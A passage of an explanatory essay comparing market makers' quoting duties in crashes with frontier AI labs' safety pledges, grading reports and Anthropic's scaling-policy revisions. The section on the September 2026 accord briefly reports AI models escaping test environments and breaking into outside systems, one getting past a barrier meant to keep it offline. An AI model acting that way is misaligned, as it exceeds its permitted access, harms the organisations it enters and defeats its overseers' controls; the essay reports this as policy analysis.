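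The argument for extending market makers' duty to high-frequency firms is that they do the same work on calm days and take income that might have kept a more committed firm in business. But specialists were compensated for their duty with information, and designated market makers are compensated with their place in the queue and their assigned shares. A firm that had to buy in a crash without such privileges might charge wider spreads all year to cover its losses, or stop quoting altogether. Regulators would also have to decide which firms the duty covered, since a firm can quote on both sides one day and not the next.

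A duty to quote might not have changed much in the futures market, where the crash started. The fastest firms there kept trading throughout, but for a few minutes they sold as prices fell. The specialists' negative obligation was meant to limit that kind of selling, but the NYSE had dropped it for its own market makers in 2008, and the SEC did not revive it for anyone else.

### Written agreements in the European Union

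The EU did impose a duty on high-frequency firms. Under MiFID II, a financial markets law that took effect in January 2018, the duty depends on how a firm trades, whether or not it has registered as a market maker. It covers firms that trade by algorithm and, on at least half the trading days in a month, post firm buy and sell quotes of similar size and at competitive prices for at least half of the trading hours. Such a firm must sign a written agreement with the exchange and quote on those terms for at least half of each day's trading hours. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/578 defines a competitive price as one within the maximum spread set by the exchange, so an exchange can require quotes much closer to the market than the American 8%.

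Even so, the agreement allows a firm to stop quoting for half the day. On an exchange that trades for eight and a half hours, that is more than four hours, and the worst of the 2010 crash lasted less than half an hour. A firm that never quotes for more than 45% of the day is also below the threshold and need not sign the agreement.

Firms may also stop quoting in "exceptional circumstances". The regulation lists war, strikes, civil unrest, cyber sabotage, and extreme volatility that triggers trading interruptions in most of the instruments in a market segment, so a sharp fall in one share does not qualify. The list also includes disorderly trading, shown for instance by many erroneous orders or an overloaded exchange, and problems inside the firm, such as a faulty data feed or trouble meeting capital or margin requirements.

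Several of these exemptions match the reasons American firms gave for withdrawing on 6 May. A European firm in the same position would have had a fair chance of showing that its duty was suspended. Each exemption is sensible on its own, since a firm with a broken data feed should not be trading, but a severe crash is likely to trigger several at once.

The EU also combined the duty with payment. Exchanges must run market-making schemes for liquid shares and some related products, and must offer incentives to firms that keep quoting under stress, including when trading resumes after an interruption. This addresses the flaw in a fixed rebate, but the regulation does not set the size of the incentive.

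### The rules in December 2026

In the United States, price bands have replaced the trading pauses introduced in June 2010. The quoting rule remains, with its 8% limit for the most heavily traded shares, and designated market makers on the NYSE have additional duties. The newest change extends the price bands to overnight trading.

ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that NYSE Arca, Nasdaq and other exchanges were due to start overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., on 6 December 2026. Brokerages and private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of total trading in the second quarter. An analyst at J.P. Morgan Asset Management warned of wider spreads and larger price moves, particularly in times of stress.

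The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), issued on 5 August, allows overnight trades from 20% below the lower of two reference prices to 20% above the higher. The reference prices are the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. If a share closes at $100 and its last sale by 7:45 is at $96, overnight trades can take place between $76.80 and $120. The bands stay fixed all night, and reaching one does not automatically pause trading. The listing exchange may halt a share, but any halt lasts for the rest of the session because the exchanges expect too few traders to be awake for a reopening auction to work.

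The 2010 quoting rule covers only regular trading hours, so it does not oblige market makers to bid overnight. The exchanges plan to collect data on overnight trading and, in 2027, propose bands that move with the market.

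## Do obliged market makers stay when paid ones leave?

Many paid traders left the market on 6 May 2010, when they had little reason to stay, but obliged traders might have left too. This matters for AI labs because turning a safety pledge into a duty achieves little if firms drop their duties in a crisis. Economists who have compared the two kinds of market maker find that obliged firms keep trading on bad days, as long as they are compensated for the duty. However, the most detailed study finds that obliged firms end up selling too when many shares fall sharply at once.

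### Volunteers in Toronto

The Toronto Stock Exchange allows a direct comparison of obliged and voluntary market makers, because it gave every share one designated market maker and let anyone else compete with that firm voluntarily. Anand and Venkataraman (2013), in *Should Exchanges impose Market Maker obligations?*, studied 1,286 shares over 245 trading days in 2006, using records that identify the account behind each trade.

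The records did not label the volunteers, so Anand and Venkataraman looked for accounts that traded like designated market makers, and found 152. These accounts often switched between owning shares and owing them, and ended the day holding little. As a check, they also compared how the designated firms traded in their assigned shares with how the same firms traded in shares where they had no duty. The results were similar to those of the comparison with volunteers, so the duty probably explains more of the difference than the type of firm does.

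Volunteers traded on 79% of days in the largest fifth of companies but on 12% in the smallest fifth, where the designated firm traded on 78%. When trading in those small companies was thinnest, volunteers took part only 4% of the time.

Volunteers were present more often when a share was volatile, on 42% of its most volatile days compared with 31% of its calmest, probably because large swings offer more chances to earn the spread. They tended to stay away when few people were trading, when orders came mostly from one side, and after the share or the whole market had fallen over the previous month. A market maker that buys in those conditions may struggle to resell, and volunteers disliked being stuck with shares. They ended about half of their days holding none, compared with about 1% for designated firms.

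The 2015 version of *Market Conditions, Fragility and the Economics of Market Making* reports that market makers "scale back in unison" when conditions turn against them, both within a single share and across many, and in large companies as well as small ones. The designated market maker partly fills the gap.

But the Toronto data cannot show what happens in a crash, because the 2013 draft leaves out days when a share moved 12% or more, and 2006 had nothing like the events of May 2010.

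### Why volunteers leave together

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) examined what high-frequency traders did during sharper moves, when a price jumped or plunged within seconds. On average they absorbed the imbalance, buying when slower traders were selling. But when several shares moved together, they took more liquidity than they supplied.

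An earlier draft, based on Nasdaq trading from 2008 and 2009, credited high-frequency traders with stabilizing markets, according to FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*. The published paper keeps the average result but adds the exception, which covers a general crash.

The difference makes sense for a firm with a fixed limit on its total holdings, say $100,000. If one share plunges, the firm can spend the full $100,000 on it, and the fall may well be a temporary imbalance that will reverse. If fourteen shares plunge, the firm has about $7,000 for each, and the falls are more likely to reflect lasting bad news. Other firms with similar limits will reach them at about the same time, so they can all stop buying together without copying one another.

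Researchers disagree about what happens when a single share crashes very fast. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 Nasdaq stocks from 2008 to 2010 and found that high-frequency traders made 1.5-second crashes significantly worse, though they call the traders' overall behavior ambiguous. By contrast, Sokolov (2017), in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*, used Canadian and US data and found that liquidity providers mostly stay through extreme moves within the day, because they expect to profit when the price bounces back. Sokolov also worked on the Brogaard paper, so its finding and his are presumably compatible, since a firm that expects a bounce will buy but has less reason to expect one when everything is falling.

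### What the duty costs, and who pays

In Toronto, the duty reduced profits but did not eliminate them. Designated market makers earned 19 million Canadian dollars on the days when volunteers were also trading, or about $245 per stock per day. On the more numerous days without volunteers, they earned $11 million, or about $90 per stock per day, and their largest holdings during the day were five to ten times bigger. If volunteers had stayed away at random, the designated firms should have earned more without the competition, so their lower profits suggest that volunteers were avoiding the less profitable days.

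The exchange compensated the designated firms for taking those days with lower fees and the right to take 40% of incoming orders at the best price, up to a set size, even if other traders had been waiting longer. It also assigned more stocks to firms that performed well. Each firm usually had a mix of busy and quiet stocks, so profits on the busy ones could subsidize the rest.

On the New York Stock Exchange, the old specialists recovered the cost of their obligations from their own trading. *The Specialist's Participation in Quoted Prices and the NYSE's Price Continuity Rule* (Panayides, 2004) examined 35 busy stocks between November 1990 and January 1991. The price continuity rule required specialists to prevent large price jumps between trades. If the last trade was at $50 and the best bid on the book was far below that, the specialist had to post a higher one.

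Panayides compared periods when this rule bound specialists with periods when it did not. Specialists lost an average of $5,558 a day while the rule bound them and made $6,640 a day while it did not, which left a small profit overall. In the unbound periods, they could use their knowledge of waiting orders and sell shares the rule had made them buy. The published version, *Affirmative obligations and market making with inventory* (Panayides, 2007), confirms that specialists adjusted their holdings significantly only when the rule did not bind them.

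The dollar figures are less certain than they look because the exchange had removed the specialists' identities from the data. Panayides inferred which trades were theirs and estimated their holdings by assuming they obeyed the exchange's rules. The broad pattern is still plausible, and it means other traders paid for the specialists' protection by trading against someone who knew more than they did.

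Two equipment failures in the week of 6 July 2015 allowed a cleaner test of what obliged firms contribute, because each closed one US exchange while the others stayed open. *Designated market makers still matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) found that liquidity fell across the whole market when the closed exchange had designated market makers. Liquidity did not change when the closed exchange had only voluntary providers, presumably because volunteers on other exchanges replaced them.

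The NYSE, the exchange with designated market makers, stopped trading from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m. on 8 July. According to the SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth Before, During and After* (2016), the average spread on NYSE-listed shares rose from 18.3 to 26.9 hundredths of a percent within about twenty minutes, or from roughly 18 to 27 cents on a $100 share. Spreads on Nasdaq-listed shares rose by less than 2%. Spreads rose most, by 51%, for the smallest NYSE companies. The total value of trading was normal for the year because orders moved to other exchanges, where they traded at worse prices.

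The closure removed everyone trading on the NYSE, including the supplemental firms and floor brokers, so the loss may not be due to designated market makers alone. The closure also came from a fault, not a panic. But Clark-Joseph and colleagues note that designated market makers made a large difference with "only mild formal obligations", which suggests that the role's privileges explain much of that difference.

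Another NYSE study has the same problem. Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng (2018), in *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality*, compared stocks that trade just under a million shares a day with stocks that trade just over that. The two groups should be much alike, except that designated market makers must match the best price for longer in the less-traded group. Those stocks cost about a tenth less to trade. But the exchange also paid their market makers a rebate of 0.35 cents a share instead of 0.30, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the stricter duty from that of the higher pay.

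Sometimes the company whose shares are traded pays the market maker. On the Paris exchange, smaller companies could hire a dealer to make a market in their shares for an annual fee. *The Value of the Designated Market Maker* (2005) found that the shares of companies with such dealers traded more often and had fewer lopsided order books. Around the time the dealer arrived, their share prices rose by nearly 5% relative to their expected level. The companies chose whether to hire a dealer, so some of that gain may reflect differences between those that did and those that didn't. Still, investors seem to value having a dealer who is obliged to stay in the market.

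In these markets, every duty that held came with pay or privileges. Toronto comes closest to showing that the duty itself matters, because the same firms traded differently where they had one, but the exchange also gave them a place near the front of the queue in those cases.

### When obliged firms sold

*Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) provides the hardest test, using data on 37 of the largest French companies in 2013. The Paris exchange, then called NYSE Euronext, had a scheme with the same name as New York's supplemental programme, but it required firms to sign an agreement and do far more. They had to quote both buy and sell prices for 95% of the trading day and match the best price at least 10% of the time.

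In return, the exchange paid a rebate of about 20 cents for every €10,000 traded against the firm's orders, and reduced its other fees. The agreement could also exempt a firm from a French tax of €20 on every €10,000 of shares bought, though firms that held no shares overnight avoided the tax anyway. After an initial grace period of two months, a firm that failed to meet its obligations would lose the agreement and its discounts.

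Bellia and colleagues searched for moments when a share price fell unusually fast compared with its normal fluctuations. They found 148 such falls, averaging 1.35% in nine and a half minutes. In 121 of them, the share fell alone or with a few others, and the designated market makers bought while other traders sold. Market makers belonging to investment banks bought the most, and lost about €2,800 per fall on average.

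The other 27 falls happened on two days, with 14 shares falling together on one and 13 on the other. In these falls, the designated market makers became sellers. Independent high-frequency firms sold in the middle of the fall, and the banks' market makers sold most heavily towards the end. Slower traders, who had no agreement with the exchange, bought throughout, probably because they wanted the shares at a discount.

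Financial incentives explain much of this behaviour. The rebate earned the banks' market makers about €25 per fall, less than 1% of what they lost when they bought. They could have afforded to keep buying, since their losses on the 121 isolated falls came to roughly €340,000 for the year and their net profit from market making was about €4.9 million. But in a general fall they risked several losses at once, and they avoided those losses by selling.

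In Paris, designated market makers could stop supporting a falling price without breaking their agreements or incurring the penalty. A firm that had to quote for 95% of an eight-and-a-half-hour day could be absent for about 25 minutes, which was longer than most of the falls lasted. It could also stay and lower its bids, because the 95% requirement counted quotes at any price. Nothing in the agreement stopped it from selling.

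The result is based on two days in one year, and on one of them the French government had announced new austerity measures that morning. The falls were much smaller than those of May 2010, and none triggered a trading halt. But the pattern matches what Brogaard and colleagues found among high-frequency traders on Nasdaq, and most of the Paris market makers' behavior is predictable from their incentives.

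Evidence from New York is more favorable to the duty. *Do Designated Market Makers Facilitate Price Informativeness?* (2022) found that designated market makers on a stricter contract helped prices reflect company earnings, and that the effect was stronger in falling markets and when capital was scarce. This suggests they remain useful in bad times, but it does not show that they keep buying through a crash.

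The exchanges, which compete for listings, have argued about this too. Mackintosh (2020), in *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?*, written during the pandemic sell-off, doubted that the NYSE's market makers calm prices under stress, and noted that most of the orders dedicated to them arrive around the opening and closing auctions. Mackintosh was chief economist at Nasdaq, the NYSE's main rival. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a response to the plunge at the opening of trading on 24 August 2015, listed "appropriate incentives" for market makers who take on heavier obligations among the ideas worth examining.

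### The case against obligations

The usual argument for obliging firms to supply liquidity is that everyone who trades benefits from it while the supplier bears the risk, so a market left to itself will have too little. The Bank of England's *The role of designated market makers* (2012) makes this case and also sets out the risks to the firms. Most exchanges seem to accept this argument. *Minimum obligations of market makers*, an assessment for the UK government, describes a survey of 30 stock markets in which only Tokyo relied entirely on the public's orders.

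But other traders pay for the market maker's obligation every day, even if a crisis never comes. In Toronto, a trader who had posted an order first could lose 40% of the incoming business to the designated firm. In New York, anyone who traded with a specialist when the price continuity rule wasn't binding helped cover the specialist's losses under that rule. Investors who trade mostly in calm markets might reasonably prefer lower costs, especially if the obliged firm will sell in a crash anyway.

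A duty strict enough to keep market makers buying through a crash could ruin a firm that honored it. During the fall on 6 May 2010, about 30,000 futures contracts, worth some $1.65 billion, found no long-term buyer. If the 16 high-frequency accounts had been obliged to take them all in equal shares, each would have held about $100 million worth. A further fall of 3% would have cost each about $3 million, and a fall of 20% about $20 million, on top of any losses in other markets. If one of them had failed, its bids would have disappeared from every market where it traded.

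Prices recovered within the hour, so firms forced to buy would probably have made money. But at 2:45 they could not have known that prices would recover, and many falls do not reverse. In Paris, about two-thirds of the average drop on the two bad days was permanent. Anand and Venkataraman note that most exchanges, including Toronto's, rely on trading halts in extreme events because it does not pay designated market makers to steady a market under that much stress.

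## What frontier labs have promised and how much they have kept

Frontier AI labs have made four sets of safety pledges. Three are joint promises that governments arranged, at the White House in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House again in September 2026. The fourth is the labs' own safety frameworks.

### Eight pledges at the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to make eight public commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI did not sign.

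Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies agreed to red-team their models, which means having staff and outsiders attack a model to find out what harm it could do. They agreed to share information about risks with governments and each other, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward people who reported flaws. They also agreed to help the public recognise AI-generated sound and images, and to publish a report on each significant new model. The last two pledges, to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, are so broad that most large AI companies could claim to meet them already.

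None of the eight commitments requires a company to withhold a model because of what its testers find. A lab could learn that its model gives useful help with biological weapons, publish that finding, release the model anyway, and still have done the testing and reporting it promised.

The commitments also cover only some models. The first seven companies' commitments applied to models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were available. In September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most powerful existing model, which brought in companies that trailed the leaders. Under the later wording, a lab that has just released its strongest model does not have to test or report on a cheaper, slightly weaker version released a month later, even if far more people use it.

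The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but nobody has the job of deciding when that has happened. The text also has no procedure for changing a pledge or leaving, and it doesn't assign anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking a pledge. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

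### Sixteen companies, thirty questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the sixteen signatories had kept their pledges by the end of 2024. They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the pledges' own wording. For example, the pledge to protect model weights became three questions, about a company's cybersecurity for weights, its program for detecting insider threats, and its limits on which staff could access the weights. They gave a company a point for each question where its own publications showed that it had done what it promised, and ignored leaks and press reports.

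The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher.

The companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, or eight points out of a possible 48. Five companies earned those eight points between them, and the other eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

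A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public proof that a company kept its pledge, which doesn't establish that the company broke it. Only one of the eight pledges required companies to publish anything. A lab might protect its model weights well but say little about how, because describing a defense can help a thief. The pledge to protect weights is also a poor fit for some signatories, which largely do not develop models. Meta does, but at the time it released the weights of its main models publicly, so it had less to protect.

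The study may also give companies too much credit. A company that was already paying outsiders to report flaws before it signed would still earn the point, so the scores do not show whether the pledges changed what anyone did. Because the study scored companies only once, at the end of 2024, it also cannot show whether they kept fewer of their commitments when a rival pulled ahead. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, setting out what they did about each one.

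### Seoul and the frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, along with firms from Europe, China and the Middle East. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

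In Seoul, sixteen companies accepted, at least in outline, a pause commitment that went much further than the White House pledges. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. Each undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not.

Each company chooses its own thresholds, taking advice from its home government where it thinks that appropriate, and a lab that sets them high enough will never have to pause. The companies named no inspector and no penalty, but they promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

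The risk of embarrassment at the deadline seems to have been enough to get most of the big American labs to publish a framework. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit, lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 as publishing frameworks around that time, while Google DeepMind updated its own. But METR counted only twelve companies with frameworks in 2025, so at least four signatories had none. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), was still urging two of the original sixteen signatories to publish a full framework: France's Mistral and China's Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu.

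Each lab interprets and amends its own framework. The labs differ in who can stop a release, and outsiders cannot always tell who that is. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders may override it. At Google DeepMind, the index's reviewers could not establish which body, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so the thresholds were in effect optional.

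### Grading the frameworks

Researchers assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and found most of the frameworks vague. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and decides who is responsible. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%.

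The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, whereas aviation has had decades to develop its rules. But the field's youth is a weaker excuse for failing to adopt practices that other labs already use. A company that adopted every leading practice in use at one or more of its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

These scores measure how much the labs have promised, not whether they have kept those promises. But when a promise is vague, it is hard to prove that a lab broke it. If a lab promises adequate safeguards without defining them, nobody outside the lab can show that it released a model without them.

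The Future of Life Institute's index covered conduct as well as documents, comparing nine companies on 37 indicators using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

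Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The grades for safety frameworks alone were a little better.

| Lab | Grade for its framework | Changes the index recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | Restore the promise to pause; use numerical thresholds |
| OpenAI | C+ | End leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group; tell the authorities when a model crosses a threshold |
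| Google DeepMind | C | Make clear who can stop a release; bring in independent auditors |
| Meta | C− | Set up audits of the framework; make thresholds measurable |
| xAI | D | Tie thresholds to decisions about release; test whether models can automate AI research |

The index's most important finding for pledges under pressure is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from their promises to pause, in some cases by making the promise depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 is the best-documented case. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

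The frameworks also got longer over the same period. Google DeepMind, for instance, added sections on manipulation, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and risks from using models inside the company. The index connects the fuller versions with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. A lab can therefore add to its framework while withdrawing its most demanding promise.

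The institute campaigns for limits on AI development, so it is not a neutral grader. It organised both the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the 2025 statement, so a lab that disagrees with the institute's policy can lose marks for it. Two of the seven experts also lead campaigning organisations. A single indicator cannot change a grade much, but the experts' choice of weights might. The finding about pause promises depends much less on opinion, because the labs publish successive versions of their frameworks and readers can compare them.

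### Three missed promises

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that and that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more. The team's two leaders had just left, and one of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team.

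That August, after US senators asked about the pledge, chief executive Sam Altman replied that OpenAI remained committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the entire company. That wording made the promise easier to keep, because OpenAI decides what counts as safety work and Altman gave no figures. The original promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, which became a smaller share of the total as the company added data centers.

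Google agreed at the White House to publish a report, including safety test results, for every significant new model release within the commitments' scope. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without one. It published a short document about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. Google first said that the release was "experimental" and that documentation would come when the model was generally available, although the public could already use it. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

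xAI met the Paris deadline with a draft. The draft applied only to unspecified future models, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. The date passed in May 2025 without any acknowledgement on the company's official channels, and the finished framework appeared in August. xAI's only answer, in effect, was to publish it late.

None of the three companies paid a fine or withdrew a product. Wildeford argues that a company can abandon a voluntary commitment whenever it likes, with little or no immediate consequence unless the public and the government are watching. In each of these cases, a magazine, a group of legislators or a watchdog was watching. OpenAI and Google replied, but Google had already published its report by the time the legislators complained, and OpenAI did not bring back the team.

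Negligence law might make it more expensive for labs to break their safety pledges. Courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do, so a practice that starts as a voluntary pledge can become the standard for everyone. Wildeford cites legal scholars who think this could already make AI developers pay for carelessness. But someone must be harmed before a case can be brought, so a lawsuit would come too late to prevent the worst harms. Also, if all the leading labs weaken a practice together, a lab that drops it can point out that it is behaving like its peers.

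It is hard to tie any of the three misses to a spike in competitive pressure. The Google case comes closest, because xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a major model in the five weeks before Gemini 2.5 Pro. But no public evidence connects the late report to a particular rival, and it may have been late because it wasn't finished.

In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a more complex geopolitical situation. Wildeford says the change may have been justified, but describes a wider pattern in which companies make bold promises under public scrutiny and quietly drop them when market conditions change. This pattern resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would be better off if everyone kept to high standards, but each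 gains by lowering its own while the others keep theirs.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also relaxed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the institute's index also records that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, and lost the contract. The pressure came from a customer, not from a rival's new model, though other labs were seeking the same kind of work. The index's reviewers still criticised Anthropic for other military work.

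### The accord of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then owned by SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 White House commitments. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because President Trump prefers that name (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The accord followed incidents in which AI models broke into computer systems. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

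The six companies agreed to set up four layers of control over the models they train and release:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
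2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord's external auditor and board committee go beyond anything in the 2023 commitments, but in other respects it requires less. As Mascellino describes it, the accord has no capability thresholds, no promise to pause and no duty to publish the auditors' findings. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, and that these had not always worked. In one of the break-ins, an OpenAI model had got past an internal barrier meant to keep it off the web.

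An internal team is also useful only if the company's leaders listen to it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee could help if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

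Nobody can fine a company for breaking the accord. Trump told reporters it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that laws might eventually make sense and agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, so the companies will largely decide what counts as good controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

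The accord had no deadlines at first, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" hold a board committee meeting.

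Dates make a promise easier to check, and Wang and colleagues had asked for commitments precise enough for outsiders to tell whether a company had met them. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether all six companies have hired an auditor. But each company picks and pays its own auditor, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then release its next model before the auditor has reviewed anything.

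## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. A changelog explains most of the revisions, so outsiders can follow Anthropic's pause commitment more closely than any other lab's. Through the first four versions, the company kept the commitment but relaxed some of the rules around it. It withdrew the commitment in February 2026, and nine months later it announced that it had met one of the thresholds the commitment used to cover.

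### A pause by implication

Version 1.0 sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The models of 2023 needed ASL-2. A model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon would need ASL-3, with stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to have each set of safeguards ready before it trained or released a model that needed them. If it learned to build stronger models faster than it could protect them, it would therefore have to pause until the safeguards caught up.

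The promise was much firmer for the near future than for the distant one. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. It committed to defining the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below.

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy. One set of tests did not establish the safety margin the policy asked for, and others left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. The company judged the risk from all four to be minimal, which is plausible for the models of 2024. The last lapse would be the most worrying in a stronger model, because a test that underestimates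 a model's abilities makes it look safer than it is.

### Looser tests

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 15 October 2024. The new version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and mostly changed how the company would determine whether a model needed them. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which goes back to the first version, gives the reasons for the changes. "Effective compute" in the table means the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods.

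| Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests at least every three months | Every six months, or whenever effective compute has grown fourfold | The shorter interval made teams put frequency ahead of thoroughness |
| Tests chosen in advance | A reasoned case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks, or raise alarms too early |
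| A safety margin equal to a sixfold rise in effective compute | An informal forecast of what further scaling would add | The science is too immature to set a precise margin |
| A model able to copy itself and survive on its own triggers stronger safeguards | The same ability triggers more testing | At the level first chosen, the ability does not warrant ASL-3 |

Each reason makes sense by itself, and Anthropic mentioned rivals in none of them. Replacing fixed tests with a reasoned case could even have made the policy stricter, because the company now had to show that a model was safe enough, instead of only showing that it failed certain tasks. But an outsider can check a fixed test, whereas deciding whether an argument is good enough takes judgement, and Anthropic's own executives made that decision.

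In version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. It said the rule added needless complexity because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and it promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. It made such a move less than two months later, when ASL-4 was still largely undefined.

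### Eight days in May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed one footnote, which listed the thieves that ASL-3 security did not have to stop. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for, or under the control of, the most capable governments. The new one excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider compromised by a state. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

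Anthropic's explanation was technical. The biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and the company thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the model anyway. For models that automate AI research, the main danger was that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which could happen without any theft.

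One objection is that a single insider who put the weights online would give everyone a copy without safeguards at once. The timing also raises doubts, because nothing in the explanation for the change depended on anything learned that May. If Anthropic had kept the footnote as it was, it would have needed to defend against more of its own staff or hold the model back. It has not published enough about its security to show whether it could have met the old standard on 22 May, so the change may have corrected a poorly drafted rule or weakened a standard the company was about to miss.

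Anthropic's other actions that month count in its favor. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, although it had not established that the model needed them. This required building and running filters on what users typed and what the model answered.

### The rewrite of February 2026

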